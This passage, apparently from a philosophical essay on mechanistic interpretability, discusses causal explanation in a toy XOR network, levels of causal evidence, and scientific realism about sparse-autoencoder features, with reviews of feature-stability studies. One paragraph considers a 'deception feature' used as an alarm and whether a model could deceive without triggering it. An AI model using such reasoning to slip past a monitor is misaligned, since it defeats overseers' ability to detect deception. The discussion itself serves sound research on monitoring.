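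### Proof or causal story

The earlier derivation of the toy network's output can be both a proof and part of a causal explanation, because it helps explain two different facts. The first is that the function gives 0 for (1,1), which the derivation proves is necessarily true. The second is that a particular computer printed 0 on one occasion. Explaining that also requires the earlier premise about working computers, which Buijsman expresses as the proviso "no bugs, no malfunctions". If a memory fault makes the computer print 5, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't explain the printout.

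The function and the printout can differ even without a fault, because computers round numbers. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out as 0.6 or as 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the program adds first. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, a difference like this could determine which one a language model ranks higher. The explanation would then have to include the order of the additions.

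Durán's point about hardware raises a further question for the causal description, which is what "setting h2 to 0" changes when many arrangements of electric charge would count as storing h2 = 1. The number of arrangements doesn't matter as long as they all have the same effect. Whichever memory cells hold the 1, overwriting it with a 0 gives an output of 2.

Some abstract variables fail this test. Suppose a researcher sets the sum of the two hidden activations to 1. The output is 1 if h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, but −2 if h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. The intervention has no definite effect, so the sum is a poor candidate for a cause, although it is as easy to calculate as h2. To treat "the subject is plural" as a cause, researchers would have to show that different ways of setting it in the activations have much the same effect on the verb.

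Intervening on an abstract variable sometimes requires more than overwriting a value. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious method is to judge whether each pair matches and then compare the two judgements. But a circuit could store whether the first pair matches and the final answer, without ever storing whether the second pair matches. To set the first judgement to "same" and leave the second alone, an experimenter would have to fix the first stored value and also rewire the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

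One may reasonably doubt that such a circuit uses the obvious method. Geiger and colleagues link how much translation to allow to what people want from computational explanations. In a network trained on this task, researchers couldn't match the judgements to groups of neurons, but they succeeded after rotating the space of activations so that each new axis was a mixture of neurons. Geiger and colleagues regard such explanations as causal, but other philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that they are.

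### Three levels of causal evidence

Researchers who make causal claims about networks need causal evidence. Joshi and colleagues classify evidence using three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Evidence of association shows that two things go together. Evidence from intervention shows how changing one thing affects another across a set of cases. Counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't justify claims at a higher level.

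Probes identify associations. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property from the language model BERT was a poor indicator of how much BERT relied on that property to predict words.

Ablation and patching are interventions and, as in the earlier case of refusal, a successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found *the* mechanism. On the input (1,1), setting h1 to 0 also changes the toy network's output, from 0 to −2, so a changed output doesn't single out h2 as the mechanism.

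Joshi and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual level with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is whether it would have answered "Rome" if its fifth layer had had the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for answering this is to infer the background factors behind the actual run, make the change, and work out the result with those factors fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching only makes the change, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability therefore rest on weaker evidence.

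That seems too strict for claims about particular activations. A network's weights and prompt determine its activations, apart from rounding differences, so a researcher can rerun the same case with a single change. A doctor who treats a patient can't also see how that patient would have done untreated.

The levels do differ when a program chooses words at random. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1 and prints "are" if the number is below 0.97, and that ablating some component lowers this threshold to 0.60. The ablation makes "are" less likely by 37 percentage points, but whether it would have changed a particular "are" depends on the number drawn. It would have changed the word if the number was 0.8, but not if it was 0.3. We can tell only if we saved the number or can reproduce it.

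Joshi and colleagues' argument is also strong when the claim is about a concept. For example, the claim "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" doesn't specify a change to any activation, so researchers can't check it just by rerunning the prompt.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported. The figure falls to 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models classified the claims and agreed only moderately about how strong each one was. The scheme also counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though researchers often use it to mean only that a probe can read the information. The study is evidence of loose wording, and Joshi and colleagues don't present it as evidence that the papers' results are unreliable.

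### Matching the answer to the question

Someone who asks why a network gave a certain output may only want to check that the output follows from the weights, and then a derivation is enough. More often they want to know which parts of the input or which activations mattered, and to find out, researchers have to change one of them and run the network again. One rerun can show whether the change would have altered this output, but researchers need many prompts to tell whether it usually would. To explain why the network learned to behave this way, they have to consider changes to the training data or procedure, and testing those may mean training another network.

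Interventions are much less useful for explaining why every network of some kind has a certain limitation. For example, no single unit of the form ReLU(a + b1·x1 + b2·x2) can compute XOR. An experimenter could keep trying different weights without learning why they all fail, because the reason is algebraic. To output 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), the unit needs a + b1 = 1 and a + b2 = 1, so 2a + b1 + b2 = 2. To output 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), it needs a ≤ 0 and a + b1 + b2 ≤ 0, so 2a + b1 + b2 ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result.

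Lange calls this sort of explanation "explanation by constraint". Grimsley mentions the bridges of Königsberg, a famous case in which mathematics explains a fact about the world. Nobody could cross all seven bridges exactly once in a single walk because of how they connected the parts of the city. He doubts that such explanations are yet adequate for networks, since how a network tells strawberries from bananas also depends on the fruit. His doubt is fair when applied to a network's successes, but some of its limits don't depend on the things it classifies.

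Buijsman gives an example of such a limit from work on fairness by Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose that 20% of women and 10% of men carry a disease, and a network estimates each person's risk. One would like the estimates to be right on average for each sex. One would also like carriers to have the same average estimate, p, whatever their sex, and non-carriers to have the same average estimate, q. Together these requirements give:

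0.2p + 0.8q = 0.2

0.1p + 0.9q = 0.1

The only solution is p = 1 and q = 0, so only a network that never makes a mistake can meet all the requirements. This explains why every imperfect network fails at least one of them, and an engineer would waste their time searching for a faulty component. To find out why a given network fails one requirement and not another, the engineer would still have to look at its training data, or change its parts and see what happens.

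## What realism about interpretability models commits one to

Engineers who look for the part of a network that causes some failure assume that the network has parts. Interpretability researchers now mostly describe those parts as features and circuits, which nobody deliberately built into the network. We can say what sort of thing an interpretability model is without settling whether those features and circuits exist in the target network, just as we can say that a globe is a ball of cardboard without knowing whether its coastlines are right.

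### What kind of thing a model is

The philosopher Ronald Giere held that scientific models are abstract objects. The ideal pendulum, for example, is whatever satisfies the textbook equation exactly, and no real pendulum does. Scientists make a claim about the world only when they add that a real pendulum resembles the ideal one in certain respects and to a certain degree. On this account, a circuit diagram describes an abstract system, and the people who propose the diagram claim that the network resembles that system, perhaps in which parts affect which but not in the exact numerical values.

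Roman Frigg compares models to characters in fiction. Sherlock Holmes doesn't exist, but it is true in the stories that he lives in Baker Street, and readers can work out things about him that Conan Doyle never wrote down. Similarly, physicists imagine planets that are perfect spheres and work out how they would move. Interpretability researchers do something like this when they imagine a network in which only one circuit is active.

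Michael Weisberg divides models into concrete, mathematical and computational ones. His main concrete example is a scale model of San Francisco Bay, with pumps to simulate the tides, which US Army engineers used to find out what damming the bay would do. He takes a model to be a structure plus a "construal", the modeller's decision about what each part of the structure stands for and how closely the model must match its target. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, attribute to Bas van Fraassen the related view that models represent things only when somebody uses them for a purpose.

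A trained sparse autoencoder is more like the model of the bay than the ideal pendulum, because it is a second network with its own weights. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, a traditional autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, while a sparse autoencoder's middle layer has many more units than the layers of the language model it is trained on. The dictionary entries certainly exist in the autoencoder, where anyone can watch them switch on and off. Claiming that an entry corresponds to something in the language model goes further, and claiming that it stands for, say, legal prose goes further still.

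None of these accounts settles whether the target network has the features. For example, someone can think that models are fictions and still think that electrons are real. Ladyman and Nefdt also observe that models can have "surplus structure", elements that represent nothing. A Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit puts the sun at rest in Euclidean space, but astronomers can use it without believing in absolute rest. Similarly, the error terms in an attribution graph make the numbers add up, but they don't represent any component of Claude 3.5 Haiku. So a realist has to specify which elements of a model are supposed to represent parts of the network.

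### The three claims of scientific realism

Philosophers usually break scientific realism into three claims. The first is that the world is the way it is regardless of what scientists think about it. The second is that scientific theories should be read literally, so a theory about electrons describes electrons, not just meter readings. The third is that successful theories are at least approximately true.

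For a network, a mind-independent subject matter would be a fact about which units the network uses, whatever tool researchers apply. There can be such a fact even though people made the network, just as mechanics can be wrong about which part of an engine is rattling even though people made the engine. But the claim of mind-independence would fail if "feature" just meant whatever a dictionary lists, because then researchers would change the network's features by training a larger dictionary.

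If we read an interpretability model literally, its names are supposed to refer to something. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for part of a network, such as a direction in its activations, and for a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the part of the network the vehicle and the property it represents the content. The claim that a network has a Golden Gate Bridge feature could therefore be false because the network doesn't use that direction at all, or because it uses the direction to represent something else, such as bridges in general. The direction exists either way, since any list of numbers of the right length defines one.

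A realist who claims that a model is approximately true needs to account for what it leaves out. Joshi and colleagues mention 2024 work by Engels and colleagues on the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders, the part of the activations that the autoencoders' features fail to capture. If this remainder is noise, or consists of more features of the same kind, the model could still be approximately true. If it comes from computation that doesn't use features, the model may be wrong about how the network works as well as incomplete.

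The dispute over realism about interpretability models differs from the one about electrons, because anyone who has the network's weights can inspect all of them and record every activation. Realists and their opponents can agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about which higher-level description of them is right, just as geographers with the same survey of a coastline can disagree about whether it has three bays or four.

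### One network, several descriptions

The toy network computes y = h1 − 2·h2. If we define a = h1 − h2 and b = h2, then a − b = h1 − 2·h2, so we can equally well write y = a − b.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the original description, the network counts the active inputs and subtracts 2 if both are on. In the new one, a is OR, b is AND, and the network subtracts b from a.

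Suppose researchers remove the second quantity when both inputs are on. In the original description, they set h2 to 0 and leave h1 at 2, so the output is 2. In the new description, they set b to 0 and leave a at 1, so the output is 1. Both predictions are correct. Removing b without changing a means setting h2 to 0 and lowering h1 from 2 to 1, and the network then outputs 1.

The effect of removing h2 depends on what one holds fixed, which is h1 in one description and h1 − h2 in the other. The two descriptions can therefore appear to conflict over how much h2 matters, even though b is the same quantity as h2. Heat capacity also depends on what is held fixed. Warming a gas by one degree takes more heat at constant pressure than at constant volume, and neither figure is the gas's single real heat capacity.

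A realist can therefore accept both descriptions without contradiction, though there might be other reasons to choose between them. If "y = a − b" is a claim about the steps the program carries out, it is false, because the program never stores a. It calculates h1 and h2, doubles h2 and subtracts the result from h1, so a realist about steps has to choose the original description. But the new description has the advantage that removing b puts the hidden units in the state (1, 0), which they also reach whenever exactly one input is on. Removing h2 alone puts them in the state (2, 0), which none of the four inputs produces.

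The point about storage is also less useful for language models. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes features as complex patterns of many neurons firing together. Anyone who thinks such patterns are real already accepts that a network can have parts that the program doesn't store separately, so they can't reject a proposed part just because it isn't stored separately.

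A third description uses c = h1 − 2·h2 and d = h2. Then c is 1 when exactly one input is on, d is 1 when both are, and y = c. Removing d while keeping c at 0 has no effect on the output.

| Description | Held fixed at (1,1) | h1 and h2 after removal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = h1 − 2·h2 | h1 = 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| y = a − b | a = 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| y = c | c = 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations would favour the third description, because that description never needs more than one active entry, while the others need two for (1,1). But the third description is the least informative, because it explains the network's XOR output by citing an XOR feature.

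Williams and colleagues think that much of the field assumes there is "One True Decomposition" of a network. They quote researchers who write of "ground truth network features" and of carving networks at their joints. On that assumption, it is a problem that larger dictionaries split features into finer ones. Williams and colleagues question the assumption and suggest explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that divide a system differently. Biologists, for example, study organs, cells and molecules, and find mechanisms at more than one of these levels.

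They seem right that realism doesn't require uniqueness, at least across levels, since a description of an organ and a description of its cells can both be true. But the toy descriptions are all at one level, and so are two dictionaries for the same layer. The toy descriptions are compatible because one can convert each exactly into the others. Two dictionaries that each leave some of the activations unexplained may not be convertible in this way, and then they could be incompatible.

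Williams and colleagues also say that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well they match the network's one real structure. A realist could accept that there are many good decompositions and still want each to be true.

### The case for full realism

A full realist believes that the best interpretability models are approximately right about the network's parts and how they interact. The traditional argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were badly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this "no miracles" argument to machine-learning models and then to explanations of networks. They need an argument like this because they require explanations to refer to real entities but concede that there may be no test for whether a feature is real.

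The argument is strongest when the success is surprising. If a circuit found using one set of prompts correctly predicts the effects of dozens of interventions on other prompts, it probably resembles something in the network. Success is much less surprising when researchers have adjusted the model to fit the data. Ladyman and Nefdt point out that the best earth-centred models predicted the positions of the planets to several significant figures. Tycho Brahe's model, in which the sun goes round a stationary earth, was as accurate as Copernicus's.

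*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes the main argument against realism, Larry Laudan's "pessimistic meta-induction", which holds that because scientists have abandoned many successful theories, they will probably abandon today's too. Interpretability has a short history, but its basic terms have already shifted. Joshi and colleagues list four things researchers have meant by "feature": a single neuron, a direction in the activations, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. A realist could reply that there is some continuity between these meanings, since a single neuron is a special case of a direction. Researchers may have been correcting their view of which directions matter rather than replacing one nonexistent entity with another.

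### The strong feature hypothesis

A full realist about sparse-autoencoder features seems committed to what people sometimes call the strong feature hypothesis. It says that a network computes only with quantities it represents as directions in its activations, and that each of these quantities stands for something a person could understand on its own. If both claims are right, a long enough list of features, together with their connections, would describe the whole network.

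There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions. But it does little to support the strong hypothesis that networks represent everything as directions, because people who look for directions will mostly find directions. There are also several reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis.

It is not clear what counts as something a person could understand on its own. For example, "greyhound" could be a simple concept, as "dog" seems to be, or a combination of concepts. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with six entries could capture this. A larger dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination, and would fit the activations just as well, but it would not show that the network treats colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one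 entry for every example in its training data.

Some quantities may also mean nothing outside the computation they belong to. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and the counter needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a similar quantity, researchers would have to understand the procedure to interpret it, and a list of texts on which it was active wouldn't help.

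A network might even do something without representing it explicitly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for this possibility in "Styles of Mental Representation". If a chess player follows a rule by consulting a mental copy of it, something still has to apply the copy. That can't always be another rule, so at some point the player must just be disposed to move correctly. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched many continuations and the preferred move came out better. It stores the preference but may not store a reason for it, such as that the move protects the king. AlphaZero runs this search outside its neural network, so the example shows only that this is possible, not that language models do it.

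Networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as points on a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, so no single direction represents the number. Defenders of the hypothesis that features are directions can broaden "feature" to include circles, but the more they broaden it, the harder the hypothesis is to falsify.

Finally, naming a feature can leave the mechanism unexplained. If we say that a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still don't know whether that feature responds only to the alphabet or also to grammar, and these would be very different mechanisms.

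These arguments make it doubtful that a list of features could be a complete account of a network. This is a problem for full realism, but not for someone who is a realist about only some of the listed features, because the arguments don't show that any particular feature is unreal.

### Entity realism

Ian Hacking thought we can have good reason to believe in a thing without believing our theories about it. In an experiment that impressed him, physicists changed the charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons, and he concluded that anything one can spray is real. Entity realists therefore believe in the things experimenters can manipulate but are sceptical about the mathematics that describes them.

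Features seem to suit this view well. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* describes how, in 2024, researchers steered Claude along its Golden Gate Bridge feature until it would talk only about the bridge and claimed to be the bridge. They didn't need a theory of how Claude works to do this.

But physicists can't spray a ball with particles that don't exist, whereas a researcher can add any list of numbers to a network's activations. Many random directions would also change the output if added at a large enough scale, so being able to manipulate a direction shows very little. The Golden Gate Bridge case is more convincing because the effect was so specific and matched the label.

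Even a specific effect may not show that the network uses the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes three claims about a feature for sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative): that it predicts sentiment, that it is useful for steering the sentiment of the output, and that it mediates the network's own decision about sentiment. Each claim needs its own test. In the toy network, setting h1 to 2 and h2 to 0 reliably produces an output of 2, but none of the four inputs puts the network in that state, so the state plays no part in how the network computes XOR. An entity realist should therefore also ask whether the network itself uses the feature.

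### Structural realism

John Worrall answered Laudan by arguing that scientists often keep the equations of an old theory when they give up its entities. For example, they kept Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light after they abandoned the ether. Structural realists therefore believe what a theory implies about relations and stay neutral about the things that stand in those relations. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes several versions of structuralism, including an eliminative one on which only structures exist and entities are just nodes in them. The paper suggests that interpretability researchers come close to this view when they treat a network as a graph of circuits and play down the individual units.

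Joshi and colleagues argue that research on identifiability already fits structural realism. When researchers prove that one can recover hidden variables from data, they usually prove it only up to some set of changes, such as reordering or rescaling the variables. One therefore recovers an equivalence class of descriptions, much as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry.

The size of the class depends on what researchers can do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same, so one needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, the toy network and its rival, which adds up two differences, produce the same four rows of outputs, but ablation can distinguish them. No experiment could distinguish the three descriptions of the original network, because each is an exact translation of the others. A structural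 realist would say that the three descriptions have the same content, so there is no need to choose between them, whereas the rival is the wrong model.

Max Newman raised the classic objection to structural realism in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's early version of it. If someone claims only that some things are related in a certain pattern, almost any large enough collection of things will make the claim true. A language model has so many activations that one could find nearly any pattern among them.

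One reply is to count only what Ladyman and Nefdt call modal structure, which covers causes, laws, probabilities and whatever else determines what could or would happen. They think some models capture more of it than others. Even earth-centred astronomy captured some, because it projected regularities into the future. Kepler's model captured more, because it implies that Venus must show a full set of phases, and Newton's added forces. Ladyman and Nefdt are writing about language models as models of human language, but one could rank interpretability models the same way. A surrogate that predicts only outputs would capture a little of a network's modal structure, and a circuit that also predicts the effects of ablations would capture more.

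### Real patterns

Dennett proposed that a higher-level pattern is real if a description that uses it is much shorter than one that gives every detail, but still predicts the system's behavior well, though not necessarily perfectly. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be much later without updating every cell.

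Futrell and Mahowald (2026) apply this idea to grammar in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They hold that "subject" and "agreement" are real patterns because people can use them to predict what a language model will do far more efficiently than by tracking its activations. Two of the commentaries published with the article discuss this claim.

Raphaël Millière's commentary objects that the test is too easy, since many stable statistical regularities would pass it. Linguists traditionally propose algorithms, and he thinks language models implement particular ones. To check this, researchers can patch the subject's number from one sentence into another and see whether the verb changes as the algorithm predicts. Millière recognises the danger that, with a complicated enough mapping, any network implements any algorithm, so he would allow only fairly simple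 mappings and would require the algorithm to predict the results of new interventions and of inputs unlike the training data.

Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the patterns are supposed to be in the language people produce or in their minds. They also think the comparison with the Game of Life may be reversed, because the game has simple rules underneath and complicated patterns above, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe tidy grammatical categories above a messy network.

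In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. As Dennett noted, people believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to that belief. The belief can still help explain what they do. Futrell and Mahowald are also more doubtful than Millière that researchers will get a clear answer about which algorithms are "the real ones", partly because a very flexible interpretability model can find structure that isn't there.

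They disagree partly because they want to explain different things. If we want to explain which verb form a language model prefers, "the verb agrees with the subject" can be a real pattern however the network produces it. By the same standard, "1 when exactly one input is on" is a real pattern in both the toy network and its rival. To explain how a network gets its answer, we need something closer to Millière's requirement. Even that would not select one of the three descriptions of the toy network, which are about equally short and make the same predictions once we translate the interventions.

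### Constructive empiricism and instrumentalism

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is the view that science aims for empirically adequate theories, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. A physicist can accept and use the theory of electrons without believing in electrons. Joshi and colleagues describe the equivalent for sparse autoencoders, which is to use their features for prediction and control without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts.

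Accepting a circuit merely as empirically adequate is less cautious than it sounds, because a theory is empirically adequate only if it is right about all observable phenomena, including those nobody has observed. Someone who accepts a circuit in this sense is committed to its predictions for prompts that nobody has tried.

It is also harder to say what one should remain neutral about. Van Fraassen distinguished things people can observe with their unaided senses from things they can't. Nobody sees an activation directly, but anyone can print it out, so a constructive empiricist would probably count a network's recorded activations among the phenomena. The only remaining question would be whether features are more than a convenient way to organise the records. For the toy network, a constructive empiricist could accept all three descriptions and use whichever was easiest.

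Instrumentalists don't require even this much, because they treat models purely as tools. Popper rejected instrumentalism, arguing that scientists test theories by trying to refute them, whereas nobody can refute a tool. Still, the view has advantages for engineers. If pushing the activations in some direction makes a language model refuse harmful requests, they can use that direction whatever it turns out to be. If a later method divides up the activations differently, they can switch to it without having been wrong about anything. They also don't have to decide whether a "deception feature" is a discovery or a useful fiction. Joshi and colleagues think that many researchers implicitly claim to have discovered such features when they have shown only that the features are useful.

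Instrumentalism is least satisfactory when a tool detects nothing. Suppose engineers use a deception feature as an alarm. If it switches on and they then find that the model was deceiving someone, the alarm has been useful, and they need no theory about why. If it stays off, they have reason to be reassured only if it would have switched on had the model been deceptive. That depends on how the network produces deception, and in particular on whether it can do so without that feature. The alarm's past successes are evidence about the kinds of deception already caught, but engineers would also want to know whether it would detect other kinds.

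## Evidence on whether the parts named by interpretability models are real

If a sparse autoencoder lists the features that a network has, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should produce much the same list. Researchers can test this. They can also apply the method to an untrained network, or to data whose features they chose themselves, and see whether the results differ.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

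Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 32,768 entries. They were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

Dictionary entries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the entries of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each entry has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if matching on encoder directions and matching on decoder directions both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of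 their entries. Larger dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Many of the unshared entries still looked like sensible features. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary was active on characters embedded in longer words, and the similarity between the two entries was only 0.10.

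This result counts against full realism, because neither dictionary can be the complete list of the network's features if a second run finds thousands of other plausible ones. It is weaker evidence that any of the features are unreal, since the two runs may have found different subsets of the real ones.

Paulo and Belrose's data make the simplest version of the birdwatcher story unlikely. They trained nine dictionaries, and about 35% of the entries in each had no match in the other eight. If all real features were equally easy to find, each with a 42% chance of turning up in any other dictionary, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from the other eight. So there must be some features that nearly every run finds and many that rarely turn up more than once. The rarely found features could come from a very long list of real ones, or they could be artifacts of the method.

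The overlap falls as the dictionary gets larger and rises with longer training. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose think earlier results were better because the dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU. Their own dictionaries used TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

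### The features that come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the network was different, the dictionaries were smaller, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

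The stable features can't be left over from the random starting weights. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, far below 0.7. Something in the activations must be causing the dictionaries to learn similar directions.

Stable features also matter more to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into the network. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers removed four for every stable one. Even so, removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the next-token predictions much more. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases.

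The evidence therefore gives fairly good support to an entity realist who believes only in the stable features. The unstable features may also reflect something real. Suppose a network stores some information in a plane, as networks that learn modular addition do. A dictionary must describe the plane with single directions, and many choices work equally well, just as one can map a city by north and east or by north-east and south-east. Different runs might then produce different directions in the same plane.

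To test whether this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. All 20 features were real, since the researchers had built them into the data, but the dictionaries could recover only the plane that contained them.

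In GPT-2, the space spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also matched the space spanned by another's. This fits structural realism, since the individual directions change while a larger structure stays the same. But knowing that a feature lies in this space rules out fairly little, because the space's effective dimension was about 60% of the full 768, compared with 80% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their explanation may not cover every unstable feature.

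They also compared types of autoencoder. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU is a version of ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature.

| Type | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
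| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU dictionaries are much more stable but reconstruct the activations less well. JumpReLU reconstructs them as well as the better TopK dictionary and has a third as many unstable features, though it uses a few more features at a time. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that a dictionary can function well without its features being reproducible.

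Gerasimov and colleagues made a more stable dictionary by pooling the features from several runs, removing duplicates, keeping the features that reappeared most often and briefly training the result. It reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. This somewhat weakens the case against realism from instability, since the instability seems to come partly from a fault in the method that researchers can correct.

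### Larger dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the dictionary size instead of the seed. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into others).

Leask and colleagues tested whether a dictionary was complete by adding entries to it from a larger one. If an added entry improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For GPT-2, entries with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest entries in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity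 to it of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues found new features like this at each increase in dictionary size, up to 12,288 entries.

To test atomicity, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and described each original direction as a combination of about four of them. It broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right original from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The breakdown is far from exact, though, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

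The incompleteness of a feature dictionary is not a strong reason to doubt that its features are real, just as the stars seen through a small telescope are real even though a larger one shows more. But a feature missing from the dictionary may still exist in the network.

The finding that features are not atomic is more damaging to the strong feature hypothesis, because a large dictionary may combine quantities that the network represents separately, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. However, a thing can be real and still have parts, as water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. An Einstein feature could be a real part of GPT-2 if later layers respond to the combination as a unit, but Leask and colleagues didn't test whether later layers do so. They conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

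### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no learned concepts. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, based on text that activated them. The researchers scored each description by how well the language model could use it to tell where the feature was active.

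The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model, but the trained version scored higher for the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model random noise in place of each word's usual input vector, with new noise each time the word occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why the randomised models did so well. A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so its activations contain information about which word it has just received. An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "whale" in those activations, and a language model can describe that feature correctly. The feature does reflect something in the random network, which responds to "whale" consistently. But it comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned, and a network that produces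 gibberish isn't using it to do anything.

Heap and colleagues' result therefore removes a common argument for the realist positions, that the features must be real because their labels make so much sense, but it doesn't refute any of those positions. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that a good description distinguishes contexts where a feature is active from those where it is inactive, but doesn't confirm that the feature has a causal role.

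Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues checked whether each feature was active on a single word or on many different ones. In the trained models, later layers had more features that were active on many words, while in the randomised models, features at every layer tended to be active on only one or a few.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran their stability test on a randomly initialised GPT-2 as a "dead-salmon" control, named after a well-known brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead fish. A large share of the trained GPT-2's features were stable across a wide range of matching thresholds, but that share collapsed in the random network, even though its features could still get high scores for their descriptions. The stable features in a trained network therefore probably reflect something that training put there, which is much better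 evidence that they are real than a readable label is.

### Random dictionaries and known features

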